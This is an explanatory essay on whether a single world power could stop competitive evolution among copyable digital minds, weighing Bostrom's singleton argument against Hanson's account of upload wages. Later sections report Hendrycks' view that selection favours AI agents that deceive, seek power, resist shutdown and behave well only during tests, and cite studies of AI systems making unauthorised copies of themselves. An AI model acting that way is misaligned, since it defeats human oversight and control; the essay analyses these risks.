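# Can any coordinating power permanently stop the evolution of digital minds?

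## Copyable minds, selection and what it would mean to stop it

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as a copy of a particular human brain or an AI that engineers built from scratch. Because software is easy to copy, digital minds could multiply quickly, compete for work and for machines to run on, and evolve as the kinds that multiply fastest become more common. Evolution has no built-in tendency to keep what people care about. If consciousness or leisure takes up a mind's time and money, minds without them may come to fill the population, though almost nobody wanted that result.

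The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that if evolution leads there by default, only a single power at the top of the world order could prevent it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that competition among copyable minds is very hard to suppress, and that the structures people build to suppress it decay with age. Both positions start from the same few facts about copying and selection. They also depend on what "stopping evolution" means, and it can mean at least three things.

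### What copying changes

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorts digital minds into uploads, which began as human minds, and artificial general intelligences, which may have little in common with the human psyche. Nobody has yet made an upload, but Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, describes how it could be done. Researchers would first model how each kind of small brain unit, such as a synapse or cell, changes state as signals reach it. They would then take a particular brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. A computer would run all the unit models together, and if the models were good enough, the whole would respond to the world as the original person would. Hanson compares this with porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Whether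 an upload would feel anything is disputed, but it would act as though it did.

A human worker takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive. Sotala cites a cost of $216,000 to $252,000 for raising an American child to eighteen. Copying a digital mind requires access to hardware to run the copy, which starts with everything the original knew when it was copied. In Hanson's example, a copy of a contract lawyer can practice contract law immediately, without going through childhood or law school.

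Hardware and money limit the growth of a population of uploads. Hanson expects uploads to multiply as fast as factories can make new brains and bodies, provided someone pays the factories. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, thinks the population could double in days or less. He adds that unchecked copying is exponential, while even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only as some power of the elapsed time. Copying would therefore outgrow any supply of resources, which is why both writers expect uploads' wages to fall towards the cost of running them.

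Today's AI systems can already be copied in large numbers. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts how OpenAI ran roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had a solution in about 88 hours. Those agents may not be minds, but nobody had to raise or school them one by one.

### Selection without mutation

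The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued that natural selection occurs wherever three conditions hold: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the variants spread at different rates. These conditions do not require genes or bodies. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) apply them to present AI systems. In their account, rival developers build systems with different features. The successful systems become the basis for the next generation, and competitors imitate them. Some traits, such as the ability to automate labour, make a system more likely to propagate.

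Uploads would fit the conditions for selection even better. They would differ because people differ. A copy would inherit everything, including acquired skills and opinions. Uploads would spread at different rates, because some people would gladly make a thousand copies of themselves while others would find the idea repellent. Fitness here means only how fast a type spreads under given circumstances, including laws and prices.

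One might expect exact copying to bring evolution to a halt, since it leaves no room for mutation. Bostrom accepts the premise: error-correcting codes, and repeated checks that a copy matches its original, could make copying errors negligible. The conclusion doesn't follow, though. Mutation supplies new variants, but selection works on whatever variants are there already, and the first uploads would surely include some people happy to copy themselves without limit. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the relevant mathematics, which goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher. Without mutation, the average fitness of a population rises each generation by

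variance in fitness ÷ average fitness.

Selection works most cleanly when copying is perfect. Variance in fitness is never negative, so average fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when the fittest of the original types are all that remain.

Selection would also eventually run out of variants to choose between in this case. New ones could still arise because minds learn, people might edit them, and AI systems might design their own successors. Harris models the last of these, replacing random mutation with a branching tree of designs. Each program generates descendants, and humans decide how much computing power each line receives. Average fitness in this model can fall, even towards zero, because programs can design worse successors. Harris shows that average fitness climbs to the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance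 of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Minds that copy exactly would easily meet the second condition.

### A worked example

Suppose a population of digital minds contains two types. The slow type grows by 50 percent a year. The fast type grows by 60 percent, perhaps because it takes no leisure and puts the savings into new copies, but it starts at only one mind for every thousand of the slow type. Each year multiplies the ratio of fast to slow by 1.6/1.5, or about 1.067. The two are level when

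(1/1000) × (1.6/1.5)^t = 1, which gives t = ln 1000 ÷ ln(1.6/1.5) ≈ 107 years.

The fast type is still only about 2.5 percent of the population after 50 years, but it reaches 99.9 percent after 214 years.

The slow type does not have to shrink for this to happen, since it grows by half every year. Over 107 years it would grow by a factor of about seven billion billion, which no supply of hardware could support, so the absolute numbers are unrealistic. But the ratio between the types would still change in the same way if a shortage of hardware cut both yearly growth factors in the same proportion. The fast type would gain on the slow one exactly as before, while the slow type shrank.

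Faster copying shortens the wait proportionally. If the same percentages apply per month, the two types become equally common in about nine years, and if they apply per week, in about two. Growth of 60 percent a week means doubling roughly every ten days, which is at the slow end of what Bostrom thinks possible. A wider gap in growth rates also shortens the wait. A type that doubled every year would catch the one growing 50 percent a year in 24 years. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the faster type's initial rarity, so at the original yearly rates, starting at one in a million instead of one in a thousand adds only another 107 years.

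However, the calculation covers only selection on a type that already exists. Lo and Zhao show that this kind of adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the better-adapted type is rare enough at the start. When individuals can learn and pass on what they have learned, adaptation no longer depends on the few who started out better adapted, since everyone can move towards the better behaviour. Copied minds would automatically inherit what the original had learned. Hanson adds that lenders would seek out the people most likely to repay a loan for new copies and fund them first. Both effects would make 107 years an overestimate.

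### Why living people seem exempt

Humans also meet Lewontin's conditions, yet most people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Bostrom notes that a man who wanted to maximise his offspring would donate as much as he could to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. People evolved desires for sex and for raising children. These desires once led to large families, but contraception has made that less likely. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that human dispositions do not fit present conditions and selection has not had time to adapt them.

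Hanson calls the same condition the dream time. In *dreamtime drift*, written almost fifteen years after his essay on the subject, he quotes his earlier claim that wealth is a buffer that lets rich people live long and happily while acting on beliefs and values that do nothing for their survival. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* reprints the passage in which he imagines distant descendants shaking their heads over the demographic transition, the fall in family size that has come with wealth. Hanson expects the dream time to be brief and adaptive behaviour to return when it ends.

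Bostrom and Hanson both offer the Hutterites as a hint of how it might end. The Hutterites are a communal Anabaptist people of the North American prairies who long rejected birth control, and both men put their family size at nine children. In *Modelling the age pattern of fertility*, Ciganda and Todd (2024) find 10.8 children per woman in a sample of Hutterite women born between 1860 and 1914 whose marriages lasted until they were fifty. Most of today's 58,000 or so Hutterites descend from about 400 people who settled in communal colonies in the Dakota Territory in the 1870s.

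The later history of the Hutterites is less helpful to the argument. Laing (1980), in *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate*, found that their natural increase, births minus deaths, fell from 41.5 per thousand in 1950 to about 35.5 in 1971, while they began to marry later and more women stayed single. By 2010 the average family had around five children. Fertility has stayed higher in some other minorities. *Amish fertility in the United States* puts the rate for married Amish women at 7.1 to 11.2 children, depending on the data and on who counts as Amish, against 4.1 for married American women in general. But parents do not reliably pass on the wish for a large family. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports a study of 10,931 English mothers and daughters from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century that found a correlation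 of 0.02 between their family sizes. According to *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, genes account for only about 15 percent of the variation in fertility.

An upload that wanted many copies would pass that desire on intact. Its copies might change their minds later, but they would all start with it. Copying would also be faster than human reproduction. Even at the 1950 rate, the Hutterites doubled only about every seventeen years, and Hanson observes that the few centuries of rising wealth so far amount to about a dozen human generations, during which the world has changed faster than selection could follow. This record seems to me weak evidence about digital minds in either direction, because copying would remove the slow reproduction and imperfect inheritance that protect living people.

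### What a singleton is

Bostrom calls a power that might intervene a *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

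A singleton can take many forms. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and was otherwise almost unnoticed. Even a moral code would qualify if it coordinated the whole world. Suppose the code requires followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another, everyone else benefits from joining, and the code may spread worldwide. A singleton can also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. But a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within its reach.

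Bostrom writes that all these forms share the ability to solve global coordination problems. This breadth makes his thesis easier to defend but less informative. If anything able to solve such problems counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton could solve the problem of controlling evolution is nearly true by definition. It could still be false that controlling evolution is a global problem, or that some arrangement could keep solving it.

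### Three things "stopping evolution" can mean

The most literal way to stop evolution is to freeze all change, allowing no new kinds of mind, no enhancement, no experiments in how to live, and no shift in the proportions of existing kinds. Bostrom finds such a completely static society undesirable in itself.

Blocking is narrower because the authorities forbid only certain variants, such as minds built with goals hostile to human values. In the worked example, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the reduction in the fast type's starting share. A ban that cut that share from one in a thousand to one in a million would delay the type's spread by 107 years at yearly growth rates and by two years at weekly ones. Unless enforcement reduces the forbidden variants to zero and keeps them there, blocking delays their spread but doesn't prevent it.

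Steering leaves the variants in existence and changes how fast they spread. In the example, a tax that cut the fast type's growth from 60 percent to 49 would be enough to make its share shrink slightly each year instead of growing. Selection continues under steering but favors different variants, so "stopping evolution" is a loose name for it. Still, Bostrom mainly has steering in mind when he writes of modifying the fitness function. It is also much easier to enforce than a perfect ban, because a few evaders do no lasting harm as long as the tax reaches most of the fast type.

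Each of these aims has to be maintained for as long as the selection pressure lasts. If the tax lapses, the fast type starts to become more common again. Bostrom's conditions for a stable singleton are that it has no external competitors and that it regulates its internal affairs so that no challenge to its constitution can arise. He thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies became good enough. Maintaining control is harder with digital minds than with human ones, because a population that copies itself every ten days goes through about 3,650 generations in a century, while people go through about four.

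A power can also only have a chance of stopping evolution permanently if its risk of failure keeps falling, and falls fast. With a constant 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and is certain to fail eventually. Even a risk that tends to zero can fall too slowly. If the chance of failure were one in two in the first century, one in three in the second, one in four in the third, and so on, the power would have a one in a hundred chance of surviving 99 centuries, and its chance of surviving longer would keep shrinking toward zero. If the chance of failure instead started at one in four and halved every century, the power would have about a 58 percent chance of lasting forever.

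## Bostrom's case that only a singleton could control evolution

How long a singleton might last matters only if the world needs one, and Bostrom argued in 2004 that it may. He was arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view. On this view, evolution has led from simple replicators to conscious beings, and culture has since made many of those beings prosperous, so the process will probably continue to have good results.

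Bostrom first answers that the good record may be luck. Suppose life dies out on 99.9 percent of the planets where it starts, before intelligent observers evolve. Observers on the remaining planets would all look back on a long run of success, just as people on Earth do, so they couldn't infer from it how likely success was. He adds that even if the rise of intelligent life was nearly inevitable, the good trend may not continue, because the conditions that once favored consciousness and play may change.

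Bostrom sees no strong reason for or against expecting that they will, and his thesis is about what would follow if they did.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom calls an agent *eudaemonic* if it is still conscious and still does some things for their own sake.

1. Suppose that, by default, agents that maximise their fitness would spread faster than eudaemonic agents.
2. Then, if some agents live eudaemonic lives while others maximise fitness, the eudaemonic ones will eventually die out or hold a dwindling share of the world's resources.
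3. Either outcome would be a disaster.
4. There are only two ways to avoid it: prevent the fitter kinds of agent from arising, or change social conditions so that eudaemonic traits become the fitter ones.
5. Prevention cannot do the job alone.
6. A power with rivals cannot maintain conditions that favour eudaemonic agents, because doing so costs it output and rivals that avoid the cost will overtake it.
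7. A power without rivals could maintain them.

Therefore, if the supposition in step 1 is true, only a singleton could avert the disaster.

Bostrom concludes that a singleton would be necessary to control evolution, but he doesn't claim it would be enough. He warns that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he treats what to promote today as a separate question.

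### Two ways for evolution to go wrong

In Bostrom's first scenario, the *mindless outsourcers*, some people upload and make many copies of themselves. Meanwhile, researchers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its skill at arithmetic, and connect them with parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can connect with more other modules and so earn more, which pushes everyone to adopt the standard. Uploads start to rent modules for what they used to do themselves, first arithmetic when they have accounts to do, then language, and finally an executive module that scans their goals and manages their lives accordingly. Some uploads keep their old faculties, much as some people grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient than the others and fall behind.

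Each purchase makes sense to the buyer, and it is hard to identify the one at which a person disappears. Eventually there may be only single modules and vast colonies of them, with nothing like a human mind in between. Bostrom compares the modules to pieces of code, which nobody thinks it wrong to erase, and the colonies to multinational corporations. A corporation is complex and capable, but most people assume that it has no experiences beyond those of its members, and they dissolve it without regret once it serves no one. A world made up entirely of such things could be rich and technologically advanced, with nobody there to benefit. Bostrom worries about that absence, but he does not object to machines as such, since he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

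How plausible this is depends on whether a human-sized bundle of abilities is efficient in general, or only for brains made of neurons. Perhaps a mathematics module works well only with a language module that fits it, and both need a matching executive. Whole minds might then be able to compete with assemblies of standard parts. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it. For background he points to the economics of the firm, which goes back to a 1937 paper by Ronald Coase. Companies do a job themselves when dealing with an outside supplier would cost more than it saved, and a similar limit on outsourcing would presumably apply to minds.

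Even complete outsourcing would not necessarily end consciousness, because a colony of modules might still be conscious even if no minds organized like ours remained. Bostrom presents the total loss of consciousness as imaginable and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

In his second scenario, *all work and no fun*, minds remain conscious but lose most of what people enjoy. Humans like jokes, games, art, friendship and sport because those tastes were adaptive in the past. They may not be adaptive in an economy of uploads, where fitness might require constant, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Play could survive as a hard-to-fake display of quality, like the peacock's tail, but Bostrom doubts that anyone should count on it.

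In chapter 11 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which deals with futures that contain many competing powers, Bostrom returned to the question of whether such workers would be miserable. *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017) reprints a passage in which he tells readers not to project their own feelings onto the worker. Most people would hate to work constantly and never see their families again, but that doesn't settle how an uploaded worker would feel. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of part of the chapter, lists some considerations on each side. Selection would probably favour people who like to work, and digital workers would be free of some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. But it is unclear whether happiness makes anyone work harder, and if it doesn't, selection wouldn't tend to preserve it. The chapter also raises a possibility that the 2004 paper leaves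 out, which is that copies would be so cheap that it would often be convenient to make one for a while and then turn it off.

The workers might therefore be content, but Bostrom's earlier paper would still count their world as radically impoverished, because contentment with a single dull task is only a small part of what gives life value.

### Extinction or a shrinking share

Eudaemonic agents could lose this competition by dying out as their competitors gradually take over their resources, which is the usual evolutionary case. They could also survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth keeps falling. Bostrom doubts that they could protect their property forever against much stronger neighbours. Even if they could, he considers the outcome a disaster, because the competitors, which he compares to a ravaging fire, would consume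 space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents would have put to better use.

However, a group can become very rich even as its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and the eudaemonic group's wealth grows by 1 percent a year while the other's grows by 2 percent. After a thousand years, the eudaemonic group is about 21,000 times richer than it was at the start, but it owns only about 1/19,000 of the total.

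Whether that is a disaster depends on where the other group's wealth came from. The comparison with a fire is apt if it came out of a fixed stock that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have used. But if the competitors created wealth that would not otherwise have existed, the eudaemonic agents have lost nothing. Bostrom partly concedes this later in the paper. He writes that the goal is to maximise the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least to keep that total above zero, and he allows that property-owning robots without any feelings could help by making more resources available. A falling share is therefore bad only when growth runs into physical limits, though a population that can double in days would reach those limits early.

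Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that eudaemonic agents could preserve themselves by paying for their way of life, as people now pay for holidays. Competitors that become powerful enough may rob them, through a coup or by influencing legislation. Tastes may also drift. If a few eudaemonic agents in each generation lose interest in leisure, and fewer agents acquire it, the type dwindles. Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good. A million people may all want it, but each knows that a single contribution will make almost no difference, so they spend their money on other things and the type disappears. Someone would have to act on behalf of them all, through taxes, subsidies or bans.

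### Why local control would fail

A single country could control evolution within its own borders, but the central step in Bostrom's argument is that it could not keep doing so. If it taxed its most efficient minds to support less efficient ones that have hobbies, it would produce less than it could have. A rival that spent nothing on hobbies could invest the difference, grow faster and eventually dwarf it. The first country would then become marginal, disappear or repeal its policy. Even if the policy stopped selection among the country's own inhabitants, selection would resume among countries. The exception would be a policy that also maximised the country's output, but Bostrom takes support for eudaemonic activities to be incompatible with that.

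With uploads that can copy themselves in days, all this could happen quickly. Some of it could happen at once, because a government that expects to be overtaken may cut its support for leisure long before any rival is strong enough to hurt it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a wartime example of the same pressure. Leaders may accept a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they believe the alternative is certain defeat by an enemy that uses them.

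A singleton can survive with lower output because it has no external rivals to outcompete it. Bostrom also considers another route to safety, in which a general war ends with a permanent alliance that protects its eudaemonic members. But an alliance with no rivals left would itself be a kind of singleton, and a war is a more dangerous way to reach one.

But a country can fall behind without being overrun, just as small countries today survive beside neighbours with hundreds of times their output. Bostrom's step fully works only if rivals can turn greater output into control over what the protective country already has, perhaps by conquering its territory, buying up its land and machines, or corrupting its officials. They could also get to unclaimed resources first, but that alone would reduce only the country's share. If its borders and institutions hold, eudaemonic life continues there,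 and the argument supports only the milder of the two kinds of defeat.

A merely good defence would not be enough to ensure this. Suppose a rival needs *k* times the defender's output to conquer it, and the rival's continuous growth rate is higher by *g* per year. If they start out equal, the rival will be strong enough after

t = ln k ÷ g

years. With a gap of one percentage point, a defender that can hold out against odds of three to one is safe for about 110 years. One that can hold out against a hundred to one is safe for about 460. A local power could be safe permanently only if its defences worked against any odds, or if the gap in growth closed before the odds became too great. The gap might close once every power had run up against the same limits of matter and energy.

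The point about foresight weakens in the same way. A government with secure borders has little reason to abolish leisure just because its neighbours are getting richer. Rivals who all foresee the race also have a motive to agree on limits, although Bostrom would count a reliable agreement among all of them as a singleton.

### From uploads to competition in general

Later writers made the argument without relying on the details of uploading. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, lists people's present inability to become mindless outsourcers among the limits that technology may remove. Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* extends the idea to any contest in which competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value. In one of his examples, rats on a fertile island spend their time making art until their numbers reach the limit of the food supply.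 A sect that gives up art to look for food then survives slightly better than the others, and after enough generations no rat makes art. Alexander's remedy resembles Bostrom's, since he hopes for a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is not itself subject to the competition.

Alexander is more certain than Bostrom about where competition leads. In a comment on *Superintelligence* reprinted in Slate Star Codex Abridged, he argues that Malthusian competition among minds able to edit themselves and one another necessarily eliminates whatever isn't maximally productive, including love, family and art. "Necessarily" is too strong, because selection removes a trait only if it makes a mind less competitive. Harmless or useful traits can stay, and nobody yet knows which human traits would put an upload at a disadvantage.

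The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls the general process *value erosion*. Just as competition tempts developers to cut corners on safety, it tempts decision-makers to sacrifice any other value that hinders performance. His present-day examples include privacy and relative equality, neither of which involves copying minds.

Hendrycks applied evolutionary reasoning to AI agents and worries about selfishness, whereas Bostrom worries about the loss of consciousness and leisure. By selfishness, Hendrycks means behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Companies and armies will adopt the agents that work best. An agent ordered not to break the law has fewer options than one ordered not to get caught, so it will tend to do worse. An agent that is easy to switch off is less likely to last than one that has made itself indispensable. After many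 rounds of this selection, Hendrycks expects the most influential agents to deceive people and seek power, even if some developers have built safe ones.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learn for themselves and acquire abilities that their makers neither planned nor fully understand. This shows developers giving up transparency for performance, but it isn't evidence that the resulting systems are selfish. Hendrycks comes close to Bostrom's view when he allows that unprecedented global coordination could thwart natural selection.

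### Breeders and feral machines

The main objection to Hendrycks is that people decide which AIs to copy. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But so does dog breeding, which has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. In their view, only blind selection, which no intelligent agent guides, gives good grounds to expect selfishness. They think Hendrycks shows natural selection only in the minimal sense that Lewontin's conditions describe, then treats it as blind. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They add that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal AIs.

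Hendrycks set the distinction aside in an appendix, saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology but think the distinction is decisive for predicting what AIs will be like. Hendrycks has a better reply elsewhere in the paper, which is that a clever agent may notice the selection and behave well only until its release, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions only during tests. Boudry and Friederich respond that such an agent would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish. But selfishness might instead come from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on and gather resources. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry replies that this idea rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

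Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, doubt in *Evolvable AI* that humans will keep control of how AIs are bred. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry quotes their objections at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Breeding animals for traits such as milk or fur didn't affect farmers' ability to control them, but developers select AIs for intelligence, and human control depends on humans being more intelligent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model, and users may favour versions that spread well or get past filters.

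Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, as medieval farmers were, and that chess programs have far surpassed people at chess without becoming harder to control. The chess comparison is weak because he and Friederich, in their own paper, describe a chess program as having a narrow goal and no conception of what it is, which hardly fits an agent that can plan and act in the world.

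Both sides agree that AIs that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous, and Boudry thinks it plausible that some eventually will. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite studies in which AI systems replicated without an explicit prompt and exploited weaknesses in host machines to make unauthorised copies of themselves. They grant that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but think it could lead to uncontrolled evolution. Such systems would be hard to eliminate, because imperfect control favours whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with no final victory for either side.

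Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised, absolute and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of their institutions. No country could achieve that alone while others let AIs copy freely, so this remedy would also require something like a singleton, at least to control copying.

The breeder objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's own argument, because in the outsourcing scenario uploads choose their modules deliberately and those choices bring about the loss. Companies that compete to sell AI may well breed out aggression and still have no reason to breed for consciousness or leisure. If such traits make an AI less efficient, a company that favours them will lose business to one that doesn't. Boudry and Friederich themselves grant that market competition can lead to results that none of the participants intended.

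In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues made an argument of this kind that requires neither selfish AIs nor a sudden seizure of power. They argue that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, that need disappears, and organisations that keep humans in them will fall behind. People might keep their votes and legal rights while these mattered less and less. This version of the argument is the easiest to check against events because it concerns living people, whose wages and taxes governments already measure.

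## Hanson's case that competition among copyable minds is hard to suppress

Hanson's 1994 essay on uploads described much the same competition ten years before Bostrom's paper, reasoning from wages. Wealth per person has risen for a few centuries because total wealth has grown faster than population. Hanson expected an accelerating economy to outgrow even the fastest possible human breeding, so people would keep getting richer for a good while. Uploads aren't bound by the speed of human reproduction, so the remaining limits on copying them are whether anyone will pay for it and whether anyone can stop it.

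### The contract lawyer

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is indifferent to having copies of herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start with nothing while the original kept her spouse, job and paintings. Hanson thinks the lawyer might reasonably agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends largely on what it can earn.

Hanson gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose human contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year. A new brain and body cost $200,000, which a ten-year loan at 5 percent spreads into payments of about $26,000 a year. Power, cooling and space cost another $10,000 a year. Alice, a lawyer, would consider life worth living with $14,000 a year for everything else. Each copy of her therefore needs an income of about $50,000, and the first can earn three times that. If it lives on its $14,000, it will repay the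 loan in under two years, so Alice needs no savings to make the copy and the loan is very safe for the lender.

Alice can copy herself again, and so can her copies. Suppose clients spend a fixed $15 billion a year on contract work, enough to employ 100,000 lawyers at the original wage. As copies enter the trade, the wage drops. The human lawyers, who have mortgages and families, quit when it reaches $80,000. The copies keep multiplying until it reaches $50,000, at which point there are 300,000 contract lawyers, all of them Alice or her copies. This happens even if most uploads find the idea of copying themselves repellent, because their refusal leaves more work for Alice.

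One willing lawyer is enough to displace the humans but may not be enough to push the wage all the way down. If Alice's copies acted together, they would do best to stop at about 187,500 copies, which would hold the wage just under $80,000 and leave each of them nearly $30,000 a year above their minimum. Hanson expects some families of copies to centralise their decisions about numbers, and he says in a footnote that his result needs enough willing uploads that they can't conspire to keep wages high. A second willing person might be enough. Suppose Bob is just as good a lawyer and is content with $4,000 a year beyond his running costs. His copies will work for $40,000, so they take the jobs from Alice's, and the market ends up employing 375,000 copies of Bob.

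Cheaper hardware would lower the wage further without hurting the Bobs. If the price of a brain and body halved, competition would bring the wage down to about $27,000, and each copy would still have its $4,000. Competition lowers the wage to the least that some equally capable worker will accept.

The process would be slower in some trades than in others. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, so Hanson expects them to replace programmers before janitors. A large family of copies may think too much alike for creative work, though uniformity could help in contract law, where it makes a reputation easier to build. If no upload has yet learned a trade, lenders could finance one copy's training and recover the expense over many further copies, much as a software company recovers the cost of writing a program.

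Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan accepts this part even though he is sceptical about the rest of Hanson's picture. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he calls the Malthusian model, in which population growth drags wages down to subsistence, a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries. But he thinks it will finally hold once minds are as easy to copy as software.

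The essay assumes that uploads will arrive before human-level AI, and that assumption has aged badly. Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and thought that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Thousands of AI agents can now work together on a famous problem in mathematics, so uploads no longer look like the obvious front runner. But the wage argument also applies to AI, if anything more harshly. Alice and Bob each have some minimum below which they would rather not exist, while an AI with no such preference can take any job that covers its hardware and power.

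### Why values would change quickly

Few people who would make productive uploads today would work for a subsistence wage. If values stayed fixed, the population explosion would therefore stop early, when no capable upload thought another copy worth making. Hanson expects values to change, because each fall in the wage removes the uploads who won't work for so little and leaves a workforce with the values of those who accept it. In the example, this happens when Bob replaces Alice, without any upload changing its mind.

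Hanson doubts that the spread of values by persuasion and imitation could hold off selection for long, even among ordinary humans. Such spread might seem to break the link between what a parent wants and what its descendants want, but parents can also pass on their openness to other people's values. He sees even less room for this among uploads, because copying is so exact.

Lenders would speed up this selection by favouring the uploads most likely to repay, and Hanson expects these to be capable people with the most "extreme and pliable" values. In the example, a lender who interviewed both lawyers would have financed Bob from the start, and there would never have been 300,000 Alices. Hanson also raises the possibility that someone could try drugs or even torture on a copy, see how its values changed, then restore the starting state and try something else. He doesn't advocate this, and he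 suspects that human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

Uploads have to buy their copies, so Hanson expects that over many rounds of copying, selection will favour the lineage that earns the highest long-run return on everything it spends, including what it spends on training and leisure. He does not conclude that the winners will be those who accept the most misery or most want copies. An upload that is reluctant to copy itself loses ground, but eventually so does one that copies itself purely for pleasure. For example, a family with a billion dollars could keep 10,000 surplus copies running at a loss of $10,000 each per year, and it would look successful until the money ran out after ten years. Rest that makes a worker more productive would survive, and Hanson expects uploads to drop only the "frills" that don't pay for themselves. This is a weaker prediction than universal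 destitution, though how much enjoyment would survive depends on how much of what people enjoy is a frill.

Attitudes to death would change too. Suppose it costs $50,000 to make a copy and send it on a venture with a one in ten chance of returning $1 million. If the venture fails, it returns nothing, and the copy runs out of money and loses its brain and body. Each attempt returns $100,000 on average, twice its cost, but nine in ten copies are lost. Many people would refuse those terms. Others might see the loss as Hanson suggests, as something like forgetting a party because they were drunk, because only the experiences since the last copying are gone. A lineage that thinks this way can make a hundred attempts and expect to double its money.

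### Bans, delay and taxes

Hanson predicted in 1994 that voters would hate all this, because they already objected to foreign competition for jobs, and uploads would be machine-people with strange values. His first argument against a ban, which Bostrom later built on, is that without a world government or strong agreements among many countries, some country will go ahead, and the ban will only have delayed the change. Hanson adds that even a world government might not prevent people from uploading and copying in secret, perhaps with the help of cryptography. This second argument is weaker, because a hidden copy can't openly take a job in a law firm. A ban that some people evaded could still protect most wages and slow selection a great deal.

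He also argues that delay does harm. Computers keep improving while politicians hold uploading back, so when the ban fails, the first uploads will run on cheap, fast hardware. If they can run at a hundred times human speed, a six-month head start gives them fifty more years of experience than later arrivals. Hanson thinks that copies of the first few dozen people might then fill almost every kind of job. The change would also be more sudden because the supporting technology would all be mature, and he thinks sudden changes carry more risk of war and upheaval. He concludes that people who care about equality should, if anything, want uploading sooner.

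This holds only if scanning a brain is still slow or expensive when the ban ends. Hanson states this condition himself, though he says cheap, fast computers could lead to the same result instead. If scanning also became cheap during the delay, thousands of people could upload in the first week and nobody would have much of a lead. A delay would also give governments time to write the agreements whose absence is his first argument against a ban. He doesn't weigh that benefit against the drawbacks of waiting.

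Hanson would prefer to let uploads in. He expects total wealth to rise even as wages fall, so people who own shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He addresses the danger of revolt by asking why short people don't rise up tonight and kill the tall. His answer is partly that blond people might be next, and partly that some of short people's best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advises against banishing uploads to space or the sea, or treating them as property. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because uploads, unlike short people, could double their numbers in ten days, and a group that expects to be almost the whole population soon has less reason to worry about who might be next.

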